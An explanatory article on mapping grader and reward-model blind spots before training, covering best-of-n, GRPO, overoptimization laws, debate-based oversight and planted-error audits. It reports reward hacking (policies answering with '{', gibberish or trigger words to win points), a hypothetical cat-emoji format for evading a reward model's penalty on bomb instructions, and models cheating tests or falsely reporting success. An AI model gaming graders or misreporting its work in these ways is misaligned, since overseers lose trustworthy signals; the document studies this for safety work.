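# Estimating a Reviewer's Blind Spots Before Optimizing Against That Reviewer

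## What a reviewer's blind spots are and why they matter before training

Developers train AI language models partly by having a reviewer score a model's answers, then adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reviewer, or grader, may be a person, a computer program or another model, and every reviewer makes mistakes. Some mistakes are random, but others recur on answers of a certain kind, such as those that sound confident. A blind spot is a describable class of answers on which a reviewer repeatedly errs in the same direction. Because training pushes a model toward whatever earns a high score, the model can learn to produce the bad answers that its reviewer approves. Before training starts, auditors therefore try to draw up a blind-spot map, which lists the reviewer's known blind spots with an estimated error rate for each.

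### How scores steer a model

Researchers call the model in training the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, so sampling from it several times gives different answers. The simplest way to use a reviewer is best-of-n, in which a program samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one the reviewer scores highest. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this does not modify the model. If developers then fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answers, the procedure becomes rejection sampling.

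Even without training, letting a reviewer choose among answers can expose users to its mistakes more often. Suppose one answer in a hundred has a flaw that the reviewer mistakes for excellence. A user who receives a single random answer sees the flaw 1% of the time. If the reviewer instead picks from n = 100 answers, the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the reviewer picks a flawed answer whenever there is one.

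Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the training program samples a group of answers, collects the reviewer's scores and works out their mean. It then makes the answers above the mean more likely and the answers below it less likely. Some older methods need a second model, a critic, to estimate what score to expect. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how GRPO does without the critic, which is typically as large as the policy, and takes the baseline from the group's own scores. In symbols, answer *i* with score *r*ᵢ receives the advantage

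*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

and the size of the advantage sets how hard the program pushes.

If a reviewer marks eight answers 1 or 0 and only one gets a 1, the mean is 0.125 and that answer's advantage is about +2.6, while the other seven get about −0.4 each. If six get a 1, each of the six has an advantage of only about +0.6. If all eight get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems for 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, so this modest run produced 76,800 graded answers.

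The arithmetic is the same whether or not an answer deserved its high mark. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, also makes the point that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes.

### Four kinds of reviewer

Human raters usually read two answers and say which they prefer. They can overvalue supportive or confident answers and undervalue accurate ones. Lambert connects this tendency with an episode in April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. When a user said they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet", the model called this "incredibly powerful". The episode fits the explanation, but a released model's behavior alone cannot show which part of its training was at fault.

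Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often use their preferences to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Reward models have oddities that no rater would defend. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, examined Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. When users asked for the assistant's opinion on politics, the model tended to score answers higher with three spaces between words instead of one. A language model standing in for human judgment preferred the normal spacing. The oddity appeared on many other conversational topics, but not all.

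An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt or fine-tune to grade answers. Its best-known failure is approving answers that have no content. For example, some judges accept a lone "{" or just the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution to a math problem.

The last kind, the verifier, is a program or model that checks whether an answer matches a known correct one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular mathematics verifiers that use hand-written rules. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. Such rules have trouble recognizing a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" where the answer key has "3 hours". Tests of computer code tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker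 searched for wrong repairs that would still pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

The categories overlap, since a language model that compares answers with a key is both a judge and a verifier and can have the weaknesses of either. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a reviewer's errors depends less on its category than on what exactly it checks and who built it.

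### Random error and blind spots

A false positive is a bad answer that the reviewer accepts, and a false negative is a good answer that it rejects. The false-positive rate for a given kind of bad answer is the share of those answers that the reviewer accepts. Auditors often combine both types of error into one accuracy figure, which can hide what matters most for training.

Two hypothetical graders, A and B, each mark 1,000 ordinary answers and get 980 right, so both are 98% accurate. Grader A's 20 mistakes are random, with every verdict having a 2% chance of being wrong. Grader B makes mistakes only on wrong answers that end with "I have checked this result." It accepts all such answers, and the 1,000 happen to include 20 of them.

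When a policy is trained against grader A, a right answer earns a point 98% of the time and a wrong answer 2% of the time, whatever its wording, so the policy can only score better by being right more often. The errors shrink the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers from 1 to 0.96. In general, random error multiplies this gap by 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate, and as long as the result is above zero, right answers still earn more on average. Under grader B, a wrong answer with the magic sentence earns as much as a right one. On problems the policy can't solve, the sentence is the only dependable source of points, and GRPO will reinforce it as soon as the policy happens to write it. If half of all answers become wrong answers that end with the sentence, grader B's accuracy falls to at most 50%, while grader A's stays at 98%.

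Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison with real models in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small language models on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer perfectly, and damaged the checker on purpose. Random error rates of 20% and 50% slowed training but mostly left the final result close to the result with an undamaged checker. They then made the checker accept any output that contained a chosen word. One model, which reached 85.6% accuracy with an undamaged checker, leveled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

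The two words came with different habits. With "Certainly", the model opened with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. Eventually nearly every answer earned full marks, and there was nothing left to learn from. With "python", the model wrote something resembling Python code, made up the output and gave that as its answer.

Blind spots that reject good answers did less harm in these experiments. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and still learned the arithmetic. Such errors still hurt performance, however. When Huang and colleagues had a language model re-examine the answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected, the policy's average score on mathematics tests rose from 55.0 to 57.3.

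Random error can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi report that training collapsed for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, when 30% of the rewards were false, although the simple calculation above predicts only slower learning. The blind spots in the arithmetic experiments were artificial and cleaner than any in a real grader, but the experiments do establish that training against two reviewers with similar error rates can produce very different policies.

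### Proxy reward, gold reward and reward hacking

Researchers train a policy to increase a score called the proxy reward. To notice when the policy is going wrong, they need a second score that they trust more, called the gold reward. They keep it out of training and use it only as a check.

The standard demonstration comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human raters, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and then optimized answers against the small ones, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning. Either way the gold reward at first rose along with the proxy, and later fell while the proxy kept climbing. For best-of-n a simple formula fits the gold reward:

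*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*).

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the original policy would write. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and optimizing past that point makes the answers worse.

More preference data raises the limit, but slowly. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of log *M* or *K*, whichever is smaller, where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by only about 22%, so finding out where a particular reviewer fails may well be a better use of effort than collecting more of the same data.

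Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its proxy reward by exploiting the reviewer's flaws instead of doing the task. Huang and colleagues observed this with a verifier they had fine-tuned to be more accurate. After about 450 rounds of training, the proxy reward rose sharply, but the policy's answers were getting worse when samples were regraded by GPT-4o as a gold check. The policy had started replying with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish.

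### Why look before training, and how

That run would have looked like a success on the proxy reward alone. A reviewer's scores contain no trace of the errors it cannot detect, so finding them takes a better reviewer, which is usually too expensive to consult at every step. By the time the discrepancy shows, the flaw has already affected the model. Egashira and colleagues tried to limit the damage by switching to a perfect checker on every tenth step. This rescued the runs that had leveled off, but in most cases the policy kept writing the trigger word. The runs that had collapsed needed the perfect checker on every second step. Wang and colleagues argue for searching early because a developer who can read a bias directly from a reward model's preferences can fix the reward model before any policy trains on it.

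Many blind spots do no harm because the policy never produces outputs that exploit them, which weakens the case for estimating them before training. One of the verifiers that Huang and colleagues tested accepted empty or nonsensical answers at high rates, but their policy did not exploit this in training. They suspect that the policy was too weak to discover it. A list of blind spots that doesn't show which ones matter could lead developers to fix the wrong ones, so Lyu and colleagues multiply the reviewer's error rate on each flaw by how often the policy produces that flaw. They call the result exposure.

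Auditors can look for blind spots in four main ways. They can insert known flaws into answers and count how often the reviewer misses them. They can give the same answers to several reviewers and study the cases where the verdicts differ. They can run an adversarial search, in which a program or model keeps altering answers until the reviewer gives a bad one a high score. Or they can state a suspected bias, such as "prefers three spaces between words", then rewrite answers with and without that feature and compare the scores.

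Most of this work starts with the answers a reviewer ordinarily sees, called the natural distribution. Training produces a different mix, the induced distribution, in which many answers appear because the reviewer scored similar ones highly. Almost all the error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected come from fixed sets of answers, and they suspect that such audits understate how often a policy will find a false positive it can exploit. Whether a blind-spot map based on ordinary answers still holds for optimized ones is an open question.

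## Theory: why a low error rate can fail once answers are optimized

When training changes the mix of answers, a reviewer's error rate can rise even if the reviewer stays the same. There is a simple mathematical bound on how far it can rise, but the bound is often too loose to be useful.

### Errors in unknown places

Geoffrey Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, put the problem in a general form in 2025. He was working on debate, a proposed way to supervise AI models on questions too hard for a human to judge directly. Two models argue over a claim and break it into smaller questions, and a human answers some of those. Irving treats the human as a function *H* that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers, because people do not always answer the same way. He then assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, in places nobody knows:

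Pr(*H* is wrong about *x*) ≤ ε, for questions *x* drawn from a distribution μ.

The assumption excludes known errors, which developers can hopefully deal with by other means. It allows the remaining errors to be systematic, and even to all lie in a single blind spot. It also applies to grading, since "is this answer good?" is itself a question.

μ could be the natural distribution of questions people normally receive, or the induced distribution of questions that reach the human once the debaters have learned to win. Irving points out that the two can be very different. Skilled debaters might steer toward strange questions, most of which fall within the small fraction of the natural distribution where the human errs. A human who is wrong about one ordinary question in a thousand could then be wrong about most of the questions in a debate.

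Developers can always sample the induced distribution by running the trained debaters, whereas they may have no good description of the natural distribution. But the induced distribution exists only after the training that the auditor wanted to vet.

Irving's proposed remedy is a rule called "Bob rejection", which works as follows:

1. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her.
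2. Bob chooses a classifier *R* that marks the questions on which he rejects the human's answer.
3. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human's answer with anything he likes.
4. *R* may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.

If both debaters had unlimited ability, Alice would win exactly when she had an argument that survives every rewriting Bob is allowed to make. Bob may mark the questions that the human gets wrong and fill in the right answers, so such an argument also survives the correction of all the human's mistakes.

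In practice the classifier would be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Developers would reset Cliff after every query and check that it does not reject too many samples from μ. Cliff would need to have thought through much of the debate in advance, and Irving is unsure how to avoid this.

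Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment. Many of the questions that matter have no known right answers to compare with the human's. Irving replied that extra effort sometimes produces better answers, for example from a team of experts with plenty of time. If μ is known, comparing those answers with the ordinary ones gives some idea of ε. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until debate stops making progress on a useful task, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this option is not very satisfying. It measures how much error the method can tolerate, and the human may make more errors than that. Using the expert team is better, but it amounts to having a gold reviewer, and the comparison would not reveal any mistake that the experts share with everyone else.

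The same discussion raised a problem with measuring errors over a broad μ. Suppose an infallible oracle that knows whether any computer program eventually halts replaces the human, and the debate concerns one program. The oracle's answers about that program and closely related programs are a tiny fraction of its answers about all programs. If Bob picks his classifier after hearing the question, he can change every relevant answer, and Alice may lose even when she is right. The rule would then block true claims as well as false ones.

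Irving describes debate as a shortcut through a much larger computation, in which the human would answer every question the debaters could have raised. If people are systematically biased, even the full computation can go wrong. Debate inherits this weakness, in addition to any problems that come from training the debaters.

### From one answer in a thousand to most of them

Best-of-n sampling shows how the natural and induced distributions can differ. Suppose a reviewer grades everything correctly except one kind of bad answer, which it gives the highest score. The starting policy writes such an answer once in 1,000 samples, so the reviewer is 99.9% accurate on those samples. Best-of-n returns a bad answer whenever at least one of the *n* samples is bad. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 1% at *n* = 10, 9.5% at *n* = 100 and 63% at *n* = 1,000.

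A more general bound covers other methods of optimization too. Let π₀ be the starting policy and π the optimized one, and let *B* be the set of answers on which the reviewer errs, so that π₀(*B*) = ε. Suppose optimization multiplies no answer's probability by more than *C*, meaning that π(*y*) ≤ *C*π₀(*y*) for every answer *y*. Adding this up over the answers in *B* gives

π(*B*) ≤ *C*π₀(*B*) = *C*ε.

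For best-of-n, *C* is at most *n*, because the procedure can return an answer only if it is among the *n* samples, and the chance of that is at most *n* times the chance of drawing it once. In the example, the bound is 1% at *n* = 10 and 10% at *n* = 100, close to the exact figures. At *n* = 1,000 it reaches 100%. In general, the bound is uninformative once *C* reaches 1/ε.

An older version of this result concerns quantilizers, a design for AI agents by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few percent instead of taking the best. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor proved that picking from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much harm on average as picking from the original distribution of actions, and picking from the top 10% at most 10 times as much. This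 guarantee is useful only if actions from the original distribution cause little harm on average. Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

To use the *C*ε bound, auditors also have to estimate ε from a finite sample. If they check 3,000 random answers and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident only that ε is below about 0.1%. That is low enough for the bound to be useful for best-of-100, but not for best-of-1,000. They must also sample from the policy that will be trained, because an error rate measured on a public test set may not hold for a policy that writes some answers far more often than they appear in that set.

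Reinforcement learning can make *C* much larger. Developers often limit how far the policy drifts by subtracting a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) notes that the ideal policy under this penalty weights each answer by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is its score. *C* can therefore grow exponentially as β shrinks. Suppose the bad answers in the example score 1 and all others score 0.5. The bad answers' share of the output then rises from 0.1% to 13% with β = 0.1, and to 96% with β = 0.05.

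Limiting the KL divergence does not limit *C*, because KL is an average over all answers, while *C* depends on the answer whose probability rises the most. A limit of 1 nat (the unit of KL when using natural logarithms) still allows the bad answers' share to rise from 0.1% to about 22%. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats.

Huang, Block and colleagues also worked out what happens when the reviewer's scores are slightly off instead of simply right or wrong. Let ε² now be the mean squared error of the scores on the starting policy's answers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy by at most

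*C*\*/*n* + √(*n*ε²),

where *C*\* measures how rarely the starting policy produces the comparison policy's answers. The first term shrinks as more samples make it likelier that a good answer is among them. The second grows as more samples give the reviewer more chances to be badly wrong. In some cases the loss really does grow this fast. For an all-or-nothing flaw like the one above, the second term is looser than *C*ε, but it applies to errors of any size.

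In an experiment with grade-school math problems, the outcome depended heavily on the reviewer. Selecting from 8,192 samples per problem with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model left the policy's accuracy 5.6% below that of a random answer, while selecting with a 7-billion-parameter model raised accuracy by 13%.

To limit the damage, Huang, Block and colleagues designed a procedure whose weights grow only linearly with the score above a cutoff. With β = 0.1, it would raise the share of bad answers in the earlier example from 0.1% to 0.6%. On the mathematics problems, it turned the small reward model's 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, which was within the margin of error. The procedure limits rare, high-scoring answers equally, whether or not they deserve their scores.

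### What a low expected error guarantees

The *C*ε bound assumes a limit on optimization. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues asked what a developer can guarantee without that limit, when the policy is free to maximize the reward model's score. They train a reward model on answers from a data distribution *D* until its expected error on *D* is at most ε. They then measure the regret of a policy that is optimal for the learned reward. Regret is how far the policy's true reward falls short of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. They call *D* safe if every reward model that meets the error limit leads to a policy with regret below a chosen level *L*.

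The first theorem shows that if *D* gives every possible answer some probability, there is always an ε small enough to make *D* safe. With an ε that small, the reward model's errors cannot change which policies rank best.

But the required ε shrinks with the probability of the rarest answer in *D*, which makes it impractically small for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁶⁹ possible answers of 100 tokens, so at least one must have a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁶⁹. Fluri and colleagues also show that the threshold can't be improved much.

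The negative result is that, for fixed ε and *L*, *D* is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least *L* and *D* gives that policy's answers a total probability below ε. A reward model could be perfect everywhere except on those answers and give them the highest possible score. Its expected error would still be below ε because the answers are so rare in *D*, yet the bad policy would be optimal under this model.

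Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The reward model learns from its training data to penalize harmful explanations, but almost none of the explanations in that data have a cat emoji in place of every space. The reward model could score harmful explanations written this way highly with hardly any effect on its measured error, and a policy could learn to write them. The reward model mentioned earlier, which favored triple-spaced political answers, has a real but much milder flaw of this kind.

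More data of the same sort may not help. Suppose there are more than 1/ε bad policies, and no two ever write the same answer. The probabilities *D* gives to their answers add up to at most 1, so at least one policy's answers have a total probability below ε. No data distribution is then safe. With ε = 0.1%, 1,001 separate styles of harmful answer are enough, and languages, ciphers and odd formatting could supply many more.

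The problem can remain even with a KL penalty. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for reward models trained on human comparisons and then used with such a penalty. The result requires every prompt to have at least one bad answer that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to write. They expect real language models to meet this condition because these models concentrate their probability on a small fraction of possible answers.

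These theorems cover the worst case, so a single bad reward model is enough to make a data distribution unsafe, even if ordinary training would never produce that model. They also assume that the policy finds the model's flaw, however rare it is. Fluri and colleagues leave open whether the failures they describe cause the errors seen in practice, and they call their results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. The theorems do establish that a low average error cannot by itself show that a reviewer is safe to optimize against. Fluri and colleagues also found a set of inequalities that determines exactly which data distributions are safe when there is no penalty, but checking them requires knowing the true reward.

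### Selection and manipulation

Researchers often discuss these failures as examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, describes them as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The first three can arise from selecting for high scores, even when nothing is trying to fool the reviewer.

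In the regressional case, the score is the true quality plus random noise. Choosing basketball players by height alone is an example, since height only partly predicts how well someone plays. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of true quality. If the two variances are equal, half of each gain is real. Progress slows but never reverses, so noise of this kind cannot explain why gold reward falls.

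Quality can fall in the extremal case, when selection pushes answers out of the range where score and quality rise together. A reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then give high scores to answers that are far too long. Causal failures are similar to regressional ones. Length might correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, so padding an answer would not improve it.

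Adversarial failures differ because the policy actively manipulates the reviewer. The *C*ε bound still holds if the reviewer does not change and *C* stays limited. But a policy that has learned how the reviewer works may target its flaws directly. A policy that gradually gains a human rater's trust can also create new flaws, which change the set of errors *B*, so the bound no longer applies.

The harm from selection also depends on how large the rare errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. Suppose a policy behaves as before except that with a small probability *c*/*t* it writes an answer that the reward model overrates by *t*. Its average score rises by about *c*. If errors are heavy-tailed, the KL divergence from the original policy goes to zero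 as *t* grows, so the policy can get an arbitrarily high score while hardly changing, and without becoming more useful. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and there is no limit to how good answers can be, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise prove that the tail determines whether optimizing a measure too hard is useless or harmful.

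Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found no clear sign of heavy tails. Scores on 16,000 answers from a chat model were roughly normal. An adversarial search found token sequences with higher scores, but they were very improbable. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

This is mildly reassuring, but 16,000 samples would probably miss a flaw that occurs once in 100,000 answers. Light-tailed errors are also not enough if the errors depend on quality, which Kwa and colleagues think they do in practice. In the best-of-n example, no error can exceed the range of the scale, but 63% of the selected answers are bad at *n* = 1,000. All the errors fall on bad answers, so they are not at all independent of quality.

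### The overoptimization curves since 2022

Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments remain the usual reference for how the decline looks in practice. Besides the formula for best-of-n, they found one for reinforcement learning:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where *d* is again the square root of the KL divergence. Here α and β are fitted constants, and β has nothing to do with the penalty above. Gao and colleagues interpret the loss captured by α as mostly regressional and the β term as mostly extremal. For best-of-n, β fell steadily as they made the proxy reward model larger.

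Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data with *n* up to 1,000, and it also predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. Comparing methods was harder because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so the same KL budget can mean quite different amounts of optimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold reward at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

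They also considered what would happen if developers stopped *k* times during training to collect fresh labels on the policy's current answers and train a new reward model. If α and β stayed the same each time and the distances were additive, the final gold reward would rise by β*d* log *k*. Fresh labels help because they cover the answers the policy now produces, but the regressional loss doesn't change in this calculation.

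Later work has confirmed the general shape more strongly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments used in place of gold reward, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well.

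The square-root law of Aouad and colleagues, mentioned earlier, rests on a proof that the gain in gold reward can never exceed

σ√(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *K* is again the KL budget and *M* the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of gold rewards, and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A faster-growing budget risks overoptimization, so they recommend letting it grow only with the logarithm of *pM*. With proxies of 0.6 billion parameters, the predicted square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and plain log *M* explained 99.0%, so these runs could not tell the two apart. With larger proxies and noiseless labels, the square root fitted significantly better.

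These curves leave out blind spots that come from systematic mistakes in the labels. In Gao's and Aouad's experiments, the gold model supplies the training labels, so by definition they contain no such mistakes. Aouad and colleagues did add noise that changed a third of the labels, but the noise was random. The gold reward falls because the proxy learned the labels imperfectly. If human raters share a mistaken preference, a proxy that copies them perfectly will copy the mistake, and a gold score based on the same raters will not reveal it. Gao and colleagues name this gap between labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work.

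### Do errors collect where human reviewers miss them?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine human blind spots in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, which Irving co-wrote. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on making AI safe, and humans rely on that research to decide whether to deploy the next model. They argue that the plan could fail even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

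They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as judging what an honesty test on today's models implies about a more capable one. They argue that if developers train agents on human approval of such work, the remaining errors will mostly be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

Part of the explanation follows from Bayes' rule. When developers select on approval, each kind of error ends up with a share proportional to its exposure, which is the agent's propensity to make that error times the reviewer's false-positive rate on it. Suppose 70% of an agent's reports are correct, 20% contain an obvious error and 10% contain a hidden one. The reviewer accepts every correct report, 10% of those with obvious errors and 90% of those with hidden errors. If developers then train the agent to reproduce the mix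 of accepted reports, 86% of its reports will be correct, 2.5% will have obvious errors and 11% will have hidden ones. Hidden errors will have grown from a third of all errors to more than four fifths.

But the total number of errors has more than halved. If the process repeats ten times, fewer than 5% of reports contain an error, though nearly all of those errors are hidden. Concentration alone does not make the research worse, but it makes a clean review less informative about the remaining errors.

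The outcome is worse if the reviewer accepts reports with hidden errors more often than correct ones. Suppose the reviewer accepts only 80% of correct reports, perhaps because honest results look messy, and still accepts 90% of those with hidden errors. After ten rounds, 32% of reports contain a hidden error, and after thirty rounds 83% do. Whether flawed research looks better than sound research depends on the task and the reviewer, so it has to be established by experiment.

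Scott Emmons, an AI safety researcher, discusses a closely related condition in episode 33 of the podcast AXRP (2024). Human feedback rewards a policy for how good its behavior looks given what the human can observe. Emmons calls it "inflation" when the human overestimates the trained policy more than the truly best one. If the trained policy also looks better than the best one, he calls this deception.

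Another empirical premise of the argument is that human judgment is systematically wrong on important research tasks. Bowkis and colleagues point to physicists' long belief in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Science eventually corrected that mistake, but they argue that safety research may not get the chance, because the first sign of an error could be a dangerous model already in use. The example shows that experts can share a false belief for decades, but it does not measure how often people reviewing AI research today are wrong.

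Agents must also be able to produce convincing errors often enough for training to reinforce them. As evidence, Bowkis and colleagues cite false but persuasive mathematical proofs, and misbehavior that seems to get worse on harder tasks. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Models will therefore misrepresent their work, but these figures cover only cases that someone caught, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to spot. Training runs in which a policy learned to fool an accurate verifier are more direct evidence for the claim, but the reviewer was a model rather than a person.

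A further premise is that whoever checks the research after training has the same blind spots as the reviewers whose approval shaped it. Later checkers who use different methods or know more may catch the errors that training left behind, but extra checks add little if the checkers share the earlier reviewers' assumptions. Additional papers from agents trained against the same reward model also add little, because the agents inherit its biases and ten of their papers may all be wrong for the same reason.

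Bowkis and colleagues hedge their stronger claim, writing that optimization "could" make errors harder to spot over time. They suggest testing ideas like these on tasks that experts can judge reliably and non-experts cannot, or on finished research that is too recent for the model to have seen. Developers could train an agent on non-experts' approval, have experts identify every error in its work before and after training, and measure what share of those errors new non-experts catch. If that share fell, the result would support the claim that errors concentrate where reviewers miss them. If the total number of missed errors also rose, training would have made the research less trustworthy.

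## Tests with planted errors

To count a reviewer's mistakes, an auditor has to know the right verdict on each piece of work. When no errors have been planted, there may be nobody who knows it. Planting errors avoids this problem because the auditor knows where they are.

### How the test works

A typical test has five steps:

1. Collect work that is sound, as far as anyone can tell.
2. Insert one flaw of a known kind into each of several pieces, such as a wrong formula in a calculation.
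3. Mix these pieces with controls, which have no planted flaw.
4. Give everything to the reviewer without revealing which pieces are which.
5. Work out two rates for each kind of flaw:

miss rate = planted flaws the reviewer accepts / all planted flaws of that kind

false-alarm rate = controls the reviewer rejects for that kind of flaw / all controls

In a blind-spot map, a reviewer's miss rate is the false-positive rate and a false alarm is a false negative, the reverse of the usual terms. Auditors need both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero.

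Planting only one flaw per piece makes it easier to tell what the reviewer was reacting to. A reviewer may still reject flawed work for the wrong reason, so stricter auditors count a catch only if the reviewer points to the planted flaw. If the auditor edits only the flawed pieces, the reviewer might respond to traces of editing. Some auditors therefore make harmless changes to the controls.

In other experiments, researchers plant a bias in the reviewer itself, either to test a search method or to see whether training exploits the bias.

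### What human reviewers miss

In 1998 Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and two colleagues took a paper that the journal was about to publish, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of its reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no real difference.

Ten years later, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent up to three doctored papers to each of 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Every paper had nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training some of them after the first paper helped very little. Some errors were easier to spot than others. More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned that the method of assigning patients to treatments was biased, compared with fewer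 than 40% of the rest.

These figures probably overstate how often a reviewer would miss a single error. Someone who has already found two fatal flaws has little reason to look for a third, and may not write down everything they notice. Every paper contained errors, so neither study could measure false alarms.

Airports test their baggage screeners on the job. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, then notifies the screener afterward that it was a test. Without these images, supervisors would have almost no data for calculating a miss rate, because real bombs are so rare.

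People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and Wolfe and other colleagues later found it in newly trained airport screeners.

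People who seldom see a target give up the search sooner and want more evidence before they report one, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. Some of the misses may come from haste. In an experiment Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff published in 2007, volunteers missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their previous answer.

Because of the prevalence effect, a test in which half the pieces are flawed can make human raters look better than they are in ordinary work. Auditors can avoid this by planting flaws only as often as they occur naturally, but if one piece in 100 has a flaw, a test with 60 planted flaws requires 6,000 reviews.

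### What language models miss

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of LLM judges, reported in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. They had GPT-4 Turbo insert 22 kinds of errors into its own answers, including misspellings, false facts, ignored instructions and wrong formulas, and students familiar with language models checked the results. This produced 1,884 answers with errors and 516 controls with harmless changes, such as paraphrases. The five judges missed more than half of the errors on average, but did better when given a reference answer.

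For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, and were supposed to check that an LLM critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code. They could run it, and typically took about 50 minutes per example.

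ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to write code reviews, both caught many more of these bugs than the contractors did. The contractors wrote shorter reviews, and some didn't know the programming libraries involved. But the models also reported more bugs that did not exist. In general, reviews with more claims caught more bugs and raised more false alarms.

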